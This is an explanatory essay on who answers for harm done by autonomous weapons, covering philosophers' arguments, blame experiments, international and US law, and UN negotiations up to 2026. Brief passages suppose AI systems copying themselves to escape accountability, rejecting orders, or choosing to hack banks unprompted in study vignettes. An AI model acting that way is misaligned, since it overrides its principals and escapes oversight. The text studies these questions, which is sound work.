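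They acknowledge that an AI might escape accountability by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, just as directors sometimes close a company to avoid its debts and then open another. One remedy they propose is a permanent record of which AI created which, so that a copy would inherit its parent's reputation.

This approach does not suit weapons very well. The V2U destroys itself when it attacks, so there is nothing left to arrest, and it has no money. It also normally has an owner, the state that launched it. Some weapons might outlast their owners, as mines do, for instance if an armed group broke up while its drones were still searching for targets. Those drones would have no owner, like the AI in Leibo and colleagues' example, but they would also have no money.

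Leibo and colleagues describe a Roman practice that may be more useful. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. They suggest a modern version, in which an AI must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it may do. If armies had to deposit $1 million for each autonomous drone, victims' relatives could receive compensation without first proving who was at fault. But the money would be the army's, and the scheme would not require the drone to be a person.

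### Whether blaming the machine excuses people

Hellström reports that many researchers fear people will blame robots to escape responsibility themselves. One group responded with rules stressing that individual researchers, engineers and users remain responsible. An army would find it convenient to blame a drone, because the drone cannot defend itself or identify a commander who ignored a test report.

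His reply extends his point that an officer who gives an order remains responsible. Soldiers, commanders and possibly politicians, engineers and the public could share responsibility with a robot, as parents share it with small children. If he is right, no one else would be excused even if the robot deserved blame. Sparrow would disagree, because he thinks that holding others responsible for an act implies that the agent did not do it autonomously.

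Hellström's reply seems correct about moral blame, but the time to investigate an unlawful attack and the money to compensate its victims are limited. Investigators with six months and a plausible story about a rogue machine may never ask who approved the training data. The Roman fund protected slave owners by capping what they could owe. Similarly, if the law treated a drone as the only debtor and its deposit was $1 million, relatives with $3 million in losses would go without $2 million that they might otherwise have claimed from the state. So a law that makes machines legal persons should say explicitly that their owners remain liable for losses the deposit doesn't cover.

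### Building a machine to answer for killing

Zárdai objects to any attempt to build a responsible weapon. He thinks that to bear responsibility, a machine would need to recognise moral reasons, revise its goals, care about things and feel empathy. It would also have to understand blame and be able to blame others.

Zárdai illustrates the need for feeling with the example of an American patrol in Afghanistan. A family sent a child out with the livestock to see where the soldiers were. The soldiers expected an ambush, and Zárdai says they could have regarded her as a combatant because she was gathering information. The soldiers held their fire and dispersed. He thinks compassion probably played a part, and that a machine without it should not make such decisions.

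But Zárdai argues that if engineers could build a machine with all of these capacities, it would be cruel to make it for war, because it would feel pain and fear. Human soldiers usually have a life before the army and hope for one afterwards, and they may be fighting to support a family or serve their country. This machine would exist only to fight. It might also get bored, lose its temper or want to run away, so the army would lose many of the advantages of using a machine. Zárdai concludes that a machine unable to bear responsibility must not decide whom to kill, and that nobody may create a machine for that purpose if it could bear responsibility.

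Zárdai thinks the makers of a machine that could be held responsible would wrong it, even if it never committed a crime. This goes further than Sparrow's paradox, in which such a machine would only defeat the purpose of building it.

The argument relies on his assumption that a machine with the other capacities would also have conscious experience. Cogley's robot is meant to be responsible without feeling pain, and Semler argues that an agent can act for moral reasons without consciousness. If either Cogley or Semler is right, the charge of cruelty is much weaker.

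Bellaby warned that a machine with moral autonomy might reject its orders. Keeping it in the army after that would look like conscription for life, even if it felt no pain. Its makers could prevent it from refusing by making it unable to question its purpose, but then it would no longer have moral autonomy, and Sparrow's reason for excusing its commander would be much weaker.

Cogley agrees that makers would have a duty to find out whether such robots can suffer before using them. Anything that convinced the dead soldiers' relatives that a robot felt real remorse would then also be evidence that the army should never have sent it to war.

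## How people divide blame between humans and machines

Cogley and Sparrow disagree about whether a machine could deserve blame, but many people already blame machines. Hellström proposed that people will do so more readily as robots gain autonomous power. He expected hardly anyone to blame a cruise missile, but thought people might feel differently about a missile that talked to the commander in flight and suggested new targets based on what it had observed on the ground.

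The evidence Hellström cited in 2012 came from civilian machines. In 1995 Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett asked people about computers that gave some patients too much radiation and rejected qualified job applicants. Twenty-one percent held a computer morally responsible. In 2006 Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds tested a delivery robot that either asked a person for confirmation at one stage of the job or decided by itself whether to continue. People blamed the robot more when it decided by itself.

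How a robot behaves also affects how much people blame it. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes a scavenger hunt experiment in which participants had to find seven objects to win $20. They all did, but a humanoid robot called Robovie told them they had found only five. Most of them argued with it, and 65 percent said it was at least partly to blame.

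It is less clear how people assign blame when a machine explains itself. According to Hellström, Kim and Hinds found that people blamed a robot less if it explained itself. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, but say that people blamed the users less. In their own three studies, with 1,153 participants, simple explanations made no difference to how much people blamed an AI system, its developers or its users. However, plainly discriminatory explanations, for example on grounds of race, increased the blame on developers and users but not on the AI system. So a weapon's explanations of its attacks might help investigators, but would probably not be enough to direct blame back to people.

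### Experiments with military cases

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would endanger a child, and cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. Seventy-two percent of respondents were comfortable morally judging the AI, and about half were comfortable judging the drone. These respondents held all three decision-makers to the same standard, and more than 80 percent said that the missile should be launched.

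However, whether the strike went ahead affected blame differently for the human than for the two machines. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a social structure that can justify what he does. For example, a pilot who launches can say that his superiors wanted the strike. People less readily see a machine as part of such a structure, even though an army would insist that its drones are under command.

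In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) turned Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was a man called Woods, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

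Participants held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. Contrary to Sparrow's expectation, these participants did not resist the idea that a robot could be morally responsible.

They also held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.65 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who read about EMEX2 rated the general higher than about 74 percent of those who read about Woods did. The average rating for pilot and general together hardly changed, so some of the responsibility that a human pilot would have borne seems to have shifted to the general. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but they found the opposite for the general. They may have meant that he still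 got less blame than a human pilot would have.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, varied the machine instead of replacing a person with it. In one of their experiments, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot. Half the descriptions gave it better sensors, recognition and navigation, and less human oversight, which together come close to what Hellström means by more autonomous power. In the story, an officer orders a technical operator to deploy the robot in a raid on a terrorist's compound. In circumstances that are not fully clear, it fires its machine gun, and a girl later dies of her wounds. Participants rated the blame from 1 to 7:

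| | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blame on the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame on the officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Blame on the operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The robot's rating rose, as Hellström's proposition predicts. The officer's rating stayed the same, and the small fall in the operator's rating could easily be due to chance. Even the more sophisticated robot got much less blame than either human.

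In two other experiments, Dawtry and Callan gave people identical accounts of accidents and changed only whether they called the culprit a "machine" or an "autonomous robot". People blamed it about a third of a point more when it was called an autonomous robot. Participants thought the robots had almost no capacity for feelings, so they do not seem to share Sparrow's view that only something that can suffer can properly be blamed.

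*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports that civilians blamed autonomous weapons more than human-operated drones, although they trusted both equally. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) describes three experiments, on a representative sample of the US public, about mistakes that kill civilians. People blamed the drone's operator less when the machine was more autonomous.

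The general gets more blame, the officer gets the same amount and the operator gets less. These results may differ because the experiments made different comparisons. Kneer and Christen replaced a human pilot with a machine, which left the general as the only person to blame. Zwald and colleagues compared degrees of autonomy up to a fully autonomous machine, so the operator had less control over the mistake as autonomy increased. In Dawtry and Callan's story, the officer and the operator did the same things whichever robot they sent. If this explanation is right, people respond to what each person did and who else there is to blame, rather than holding a fixed view that autonomy excuses commanders.

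### When the roles change

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested this more systematically with a civilian crime. In its stories, a user and an AI contribute in different ways to hacking bank accounts. About 50 to 80 British and American participants per version rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

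| Story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the user to make money by hacking banks, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the user to make money, and he chooses to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

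Judgements about who caused the losses followed much the same pattern. Blame shifted to the AI when it chose the means, but did not shift further when it also chose the aim. Hellström's proposition therefore seems to hold for the first increase in autonomy but not the second. Even the first shift is hard to interpret, because the user orders a crime in the first story but not in the second. His share of the blame would presumably have fallen even if he had given the innocent instruction to a person.

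The second and last stories are the most relevant to a commander. A man who told an AI to make money got 50 points of blame when it turned to crime, while an AI that gave a man the same instruction got only 26. People apparently hold a person more responsible for how a machine carries out instructions than they hold a machine for how a person does. An officer who tells a drone to cut an enemy supply line should not count on the public to excuse her if it bombs a hospital, even though she didn't order that.

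Carro and Lagnado also added people and parts to the second story. When they mentioned a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. Ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI hardly changed. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. The user acted the same way, but his blame rating fell from 50 to 28. A modern weapon has many components, so an account that names each of them may make the person who launched the weapon look less important.

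### The operator as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the operator nearest to an accident, who takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver from the full force of a crash, the operator protects the system and its designers from blame.

An accident during the invasion of Iraq shows how this can happen. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, so it would be true, and very simple, to say that they killed two allies by mistake.

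A British board of inquiry found a longer list of causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The soldiers' training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The board therefore did not treat the soldiers as a crumple zone, but it took an investigation to find these other causes, which were less obvious than who had fired.

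Experiments give this idea some support. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a bad moral outcome, people held a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. This matches what Kneer and Christen found for the general. But blame fell in Zwald and colleagues' study, so operators of autonomous weapons will not always become crumple zones. The risk is probably greatest where the operator formally makes the final decision, as the Patriot's soldiers did, because onlookers will assume she had real control.

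Operators may judge their own responsibility differently from the public. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, a study from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, participants made moral decisions with support from an aggressive AI, a cautious AI or none. The AI's advice influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none. *Don't blame me* (2026) examined people who oversaw an AI while a support system left them six, four, two or only one way to intervene. Having fewer options did not make them hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. An operator who has only one way to intervene may therefore feel little responsibility for a strike without blaming the manufacturer, while the public may still blame her.

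### When jurors may not blame the machine

A machine cannot pay damages, so courts have to assign its share of the blame to someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied who receives that share, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases of accidental harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping in which a cloned voice deceived the victims. The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

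Thirty-six percent of jurors had initially given the AI some of the fault. Some of that fault often shifted to the victim or the user instead of all passing to the company. This happened in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

Suppose a juror assigns 50 percent of the blame to the company, 30 to the user, 20 to the AI and none to the victim. If the AI's share passes to the company, a victim who lost $100,000 can recover the full amount. If the AI's share passes to the victim, she can recover only $80,000 under a rule that deducts her share. Under the stricter American rule of contributory negligence, which bars a claim by anyone even partly at fault, she gets nothing. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained such rules to jurors and showed them the payout under each division of blame.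 Few jurors changed their answers enough to move a party across one of the rules' thresholds.

These cases are very different from war, and military investigators do not divide fault into percentages. But investigators also have to decide how to assign blame when they can trace part of what happened to a machine and no further. For example, if a drone fires on a car at a checkpoint, they might put more weight on the driver's failure to understand the signs than if a soldier had fired.

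### From blame to prosecution

None of these experiments shows that anyone deserves the blame. A lieutenant would still be innocent of a fault that the manufacturer had hidden from her, even if 80 percent of the public blamed her for it. A drone would not understand what it had done wrong just because the same share of people blamed it.

Some of the ratings may not be judgements about the case. Lima and colleagues found that how much people blamed a machine depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame machines at all. Considerations of fairness and harm affected how much people blamed designers and users, but had little or no effect on how much they blamed the machine. Kneer and Christen suggest that some people may misunderstand what autonomous systems are and think they can be malicious or reckless. Others may be using a mental shortcut, blaming a system without really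 believing that it has intentions.

The participants also had an easier task than a court or the public would. They read short stories that told them who had done what, and Kneer and Christen's story left no doubt that the AI had made the decision. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to infer that from wreckage. In most of the experiments, participants could also rate each party separately, so they could blame the robot without blaming the officer any less, whereas prosecutors have to choose whom to pursue.

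Public blame matters because it affects which cases politicians and prosecutors think worth pursuing. The philosopher John Danaher, whose argument Kneer and Christen set out to test, describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. He fears that people will then find a scapegoat, or lose confidence in the law if the courts refuse to punish one. Kneer and Christen warn of the opposite danger, that people will blame the machine when a human is guilty. They think that people with something to hide could encourage this.

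The evidence on that danger is mixed for commanders. In Dawtry and Callan's experiment, the officer's rating was about a point and a half higher than even the more sophisticated robot's, and calling a machine an "autonomous robot" did not reduce the blame on the manager in charge of safety. People who answered like this would probably support an investigation of the officer. However, Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. People may blame a commander and still be less willing to punish her if she delegated the task to a machine.

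Makers are more likely to be overlooked. Neither Kneer and Christen nor Dawtry and Callan asked about the company that built the weapon. Carro and Lagnado asked about a developer, which their participants readily treated as a cause, but only after the story had mentioned that it had skipped tests. An army that wanted to protect its officers would therefore have a reason to publicise a manufacturer's failures, and the manufacturer would have a reason to draw attention to the operator. If the public account of the Patriot accident had mentioned only the soldiers who fired, few people would have asked who wrote the computer's criteria.

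## How law and military rules assign accountability

A court needs legal grounds to act, however strongly the public blames someone for an attack. After an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, the victims' government can hold the attacking state responsible, prosecutors can charge the person who launched the weapon or that person's commander, and the victims' relatives can sue the weapon's manufacturer.

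Iran and the victims' relatives pursued several of these options after the Vincennes disaster of 1988, which killed 290 people. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The case ended in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims without admitting liability. Relatives also sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, the ship's computerised air-defence system. An American appeals court rejected that claim in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because US law bars claims over combat. No court tried the captain or his crew, and no judge decided who was at fault. People made the decision to fire. If a machine had made it, some of these cases would have been harder to bring and others easier.

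### The state that sent the weapon

To hold a state responsible, a claimant must show that the conduct was the state's own and that it broke an international obligation. The first is usually easy to show because, under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is found guilty. If a Russian unit launches a V2U drone, the strike counts as Russia's conduct, whatever target the software selects. Autonomy matters here mainly because a drone that sends no radio signals is harder to trace to whoever launched it.

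Proving a violation is harder, because a civilian death is not enough to show that an attack was unlawful. The law permits some expected civilian harm, and lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has broken the rule of distinction. Investigators can ask what a soldier saw and believed when he attacked, but if an autonomous drone carried out the attack, they have to ask whether the army should have launched it in that place with those settings. To answer that, they need test reports that the army can keep secret.

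Even a good claim against a state may have no court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it also ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Families therefore usually depend on their own government to pursue their claims.

### The person who launched it

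The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Court's judges have read the second condition as requiring virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough.

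An officer who gives a drone the target profile of a school bus is as guilty as if she had fired a rifle at one. Guilt is harder to establish when she sends the drone after army trucks and it hits a school bus. The prosecutor has to prove what she knew and intended, and the more the drone decides for itself, the less she knows about any particular attack.

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 500 attacks. Over 500 attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63 percent, and over 5,000 it is practically certain. An officer who ordered all 5,000 would probably not be convicted of attacking civilians, even if a prosecutor argued that she knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. That crime requires that civilians were the object of the attack, and an artillery commander in a long war also knows that some shells will go astray. A separate crime, launching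 an attack while knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, might cover an officer who sent the drone into a crowded market, but it also depends on what she knew.

Other courts have set a lower standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. National military law can require even less. American law, for example, lets the military punish a soldier who neglects a duty through carelessness.

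Militaries often discipline their members rather than prosecute them. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because the crew did not know the building was a hospital. That defence would be even stronger for an officer who launched a drone and never saw its target.

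### The commander and the missing subordinate

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders criminally responsible for some crimes that they did not order. A prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused had effective command or authority over certain forces, and control of them;
2. those forces committed a crime that the Court can try;
3. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly;
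4. the commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known;
5. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

This route is attractive for autonomous weapons because the words "should have known" cover carelessness, which Article 30 does not. If a drone counted as a subordinate, a warning that the commander neglected to read might be enough to convict her.

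But the article does not fit drones well. The Court tries only human beings, and its crimes require a guilty mind, so a drone that bombs prisoners has not committed a crime for which its commander could answer. The last requirement also makes little sense, because a commander can ground a faulty drone but cannot hand it over to the military police. Courts could stretch the article by treating the drone as a soldier, but they would then convict the commander of failing to prevent a crime that nobody committed. It would be more honest for legislatures to create a new offence of deploying a weapon without taking reasonable care to find out whether it was safe.

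Article 28 still applies if a human subordinate uses the drone to commit a crime, for example if a lieutenant sets it to hunt ambulances and his colonel knows but does nothing. As software replaces lieutenants, though, a colonel will have fewer human subordinates whose crimes he could be liable for. Commanders are hard to convict even when their troops are human. In 2018 the Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to control troops in another country.

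### The company that made it

In a product liability claim, relatives of someone killed by a weapon must show that a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings caused the death. They do not have to prove that anyone intended harm. Autonomy may help their claim, because the maker can blame a pilot who misreads a screen, but if the weapon chooses its own target, the mistake is more likely to come from the design. The claim is harder to prove if the weapon keeps learning, because the maker can say that the fault developed after delivery.

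American law protects arms makers in another way. In 1983 a Marine helicopter pilot, David Boyle, survived a crash into the sea but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers the contractor knew about and the government did not.

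A company that trained a neural network might find the first of these conditions hard to meet. If a defence ministry asks only for a drone that finds tanks, it has not approved a precise design for how the drone tells a tank from a tractor. But the bar on claims arising from combat, which defeated the airliner victims' families, would probably still protect the company. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires courts to consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. Lawmakers wrote the directive with consumers in mind, and it is unclear whether it would help victims of a drone strike abroad.

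### Two failures on the same road

Suppose an army sends a drone to hunt supply trucks along a road, and the drone destroys a bus, killing eleven civilians. In one version, tests had shown that the drone mistakes buses for trucks when dust covers their windows. The officer had read the report but launched the drone on a dusty day. In the other version, the drone had passed every reasonable test, but the bus company had just fitted solar panels to the roof, and the software mistook their grid for the frame of an army truck.

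| Legal route | Dusty windows | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against the state | Strong, because the army did not take feasible precautions | Weak, because the attack was the state's act but perhaps not a violation |
| War crime charge against the officer | Likely to fail at the International Criminal Court, because she took a risk but did not intend or expect to hit a bus | Fails |
| Military discipline, or a national charge of negligence | Likely to succeed | Fails |
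| Charge against her commander under Article 28 | Fails unless the officer herself committed a crime | Fails |
| Claim against the maker | Strong in principle if the maker hid the fault, weaker if it warned the army, and probably barred in the United States either way | Doubtful, because the maker had no reason to test for the panels |

The dusty version is more troubling because almost every moral theory would hold the officer responsible, yet the main international crime does not cover what she did. This is a gap in the law, not a responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense. It exists because war crimes mostly require intent, so it would also protect a pilot who bombed the bus through carelessness. Autonomous weapons make the gap matter more because more errors will come from decisions about risk that someone made hours or years earlier.

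### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a way to fill this gap. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. A driver who kills a pedestrian may owe the family damages without being a murderer, and Crootof thinks international law needs a similar distinction. Individuals who act wilfully would still be responsible for war crimes. The state would have to pay for war torts, which are serious violations of the law of war, even if nobody had acted with intent or recklessness. She later extended the idea to civilians harmed by lawful attacks.

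In both versions of the bus attack, the families would have to show that the bus was civilian and that the state's drone destroyed it. Greater autonomy would not make their claim harder to prove, because they would not have to reconstruct the software's processing or the officer's reasoning.

States have already accepted liability without fault for spacecraft. Under a 1972 treaty, the launching state must pay for any damage a spacecraft does on the ground. In 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid three million.

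Liability would also give armies a reason to improve their weapons, but the strength of that reason would depend on how much they owed for each death. If two of an army's 1,000 drone attacks hit the wrong vehicle and each killed three people, the army would owe $1.8 million at $300,000 per death. A software fix that halved the errors would save $900,000, so an army that cared only about money would not pay $5 million for it. A rich state could keep paying compensation instead of preventing the deaths. The states that own these weapons would also have to agree to the scheme, and compensation does not meet Sparrow's demand that a person be responsible. Still, it would give the families more than they can get now when nobody is guilty.

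### Meaningful human control

The alternative is to prevent the gap by ensuring that someone can always answer for the weapon. Campaigners have called this "meaningful human control" since 2013, and the phrase caught on partly because states could endorse it without defining it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

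Under one condition, which they call "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The system includes the people and procedures as well as the machine. If an army wants to attack trucks only while they carry troops, either the software or an officer should call off the attack once the troops have left.

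The other condition, "tracing", is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what its effects may be, and must recognise that others can fairly hold him or her responsible for what it does.

On this account, having someone press a button is neither sufficient nor necessary. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the final say, but the system did badly on both conditions because the software was unsuitable and the training was poor. A Phalanx that fires by itself at missiles over empty sea could satisfy both conditions if its captain knows its limits.

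The tracing condition may be harder to meet than it seems, because understanding and authority often belong to different people. An engineer may know how the network fails but have no say over where the army uses it, while the general who decides may know only what was in the sales presentation. It is also unclear whose reasons the weapon should track. For example, a general may want a quick victory while a legal adviser wants him to wait until the road is clear.

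Control does not guarantee lawful behaviour either. If a general uses a perfectly obedient weapon to massacre a village, he is guilty because he controlled it. Stop Killer Robots asserts in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. That is plausible for individuals, but a state can owe compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled, just as the Soviet Union owed compensation for its satellite.

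### Testing, limits and records

States have been discussing how to put human control into practice under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of possible rules, lists many of the practical measures.

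Before using a weapon, states should review whether it is lawful and test it, including with realistic simulations. They should review it again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or attacks targets. A software update can change a weapon enough that earlier tests no longer apply. A human within a responsible chain of command has to assess the legal obligations. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

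Limiting how long a drone can select targets can greatly reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose 40 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, and the drone has an independent 1 in 200 chance of mistaking each for a target. In 20 minutes about 13 vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 6 percent. In six hours 240 pass, and the chance is about 70 percent. The time limit also makes responsibility clearer, because an officer who knew these figures and chose six hours could hardly say she had not foreseen what happened.

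The draft also addresses machines that change their own behaviour after their makers have tested them, which were Matthias and Sparrow's greatest worry. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. A drone under this rule could still make mistakes, but it would be much less likely to acquire new aims in the field.

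Investigators also need records. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate said that a person can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable. He added that nobody can investigate an attack afterwards or hold an individual accountable unless the weapon's behaviour is traceable and explainable. Responding to similar wording, Russia's delegate said it was unclear what these terms meant or how anyone would apply them.

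For a drone like the V2U, which destroys itself and may have no radio link, the useful records are those made before launch. They would include the software version, the target profile, the test results, the limits on the mission and the name of the person who approved it. Investigators cannot learn from these why the drone selected the bus, but they can learn whether someone had warned the officer about dust. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in early 2026, 35 of the 80 states at a conference on military AI signed recommendations that armies document such decisions. The United States and China did not sign.

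A defence ministry has the most power to insist on records before it buys a weapon. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a meeting on military procurement whose organisers described procurement as the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A ministry that forgets to ask for a log may find that the company owns the data or that no data was recorded.

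### What states have agreed at the United Nations

The expert group has accepted since 2018 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States endorsed this in 2019 as one of eleven guiding principles. Under this principle, blaming the weapon is not a defence, but the principle does not specify which person is accountable.

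The December 2025 draft goes a little further. It holds states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible for their decisions throughout a weapon's life. States must ensure individual accountability through a responsible human chain of command and have effective ways to investigate possible violations. They should also give personnel understandable interfaces, instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The draft creates no new crime and gives victims no right to compensation. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft called for human control without clearly banning weapons that lack it.

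Several of these passages became weaker in the week before the group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations, which it regarded as interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the paragraph left each state free to choose its own methods. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept only what he considered essential in that part of the text. He also removed a paragraph about making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, which was the part most relevant to manufacturers.

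One American objection supported the principle of human accountability. The draft prohibited making civilians the object of an attack "by LAWS". The US delegate pointed out that weapons are not persons and proposed "by means of LAWS", which makes it clearer that a human is the attacker.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" also became "control and human judgment". Greece's delegate told the United Nations he could accept the new wording because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood the wording to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control of a weapon.

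The chair also explained that the group counts a weapon as autonomous if people give it a category of targets, such as tanks, and it picks which ones to attack, but not if people have identified a particular formation for it to attack. A swarm that hunts down the scattered tanks of one chosen brigade therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if no person chooses the individual tanks, and the provisions on human control might not apply to it.

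In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called an earlier version of the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, but regretted that it neither banned weapons aimed at people nor limited the others to targeting objects that are military by nature. Austria later said the final text was well below its expectations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted states to use the text as the basis for negotiating a treaty.

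At the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the 128 member states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference did not agree to negotiate the instrument. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

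The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and at the preparatory meeting it added that each state should decide how to exercise human control. China had asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, without committing itself to a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. A year earlier, 42 had signed a statement saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The two figures measure slightly different things, but support has clearly grown.

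Under the CCW's rules, however, one state can block a decision that 127 others support. Thöni's government called the result a significant step forward, and Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions seem fair. States have never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but the countries most likely to use them can still prevent it from becoming binding.

### American policy and the companies' own limits

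Until there is a treaty on autonomous weapons, each country's own rules matter more. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Many new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement if there is an urgent military need.

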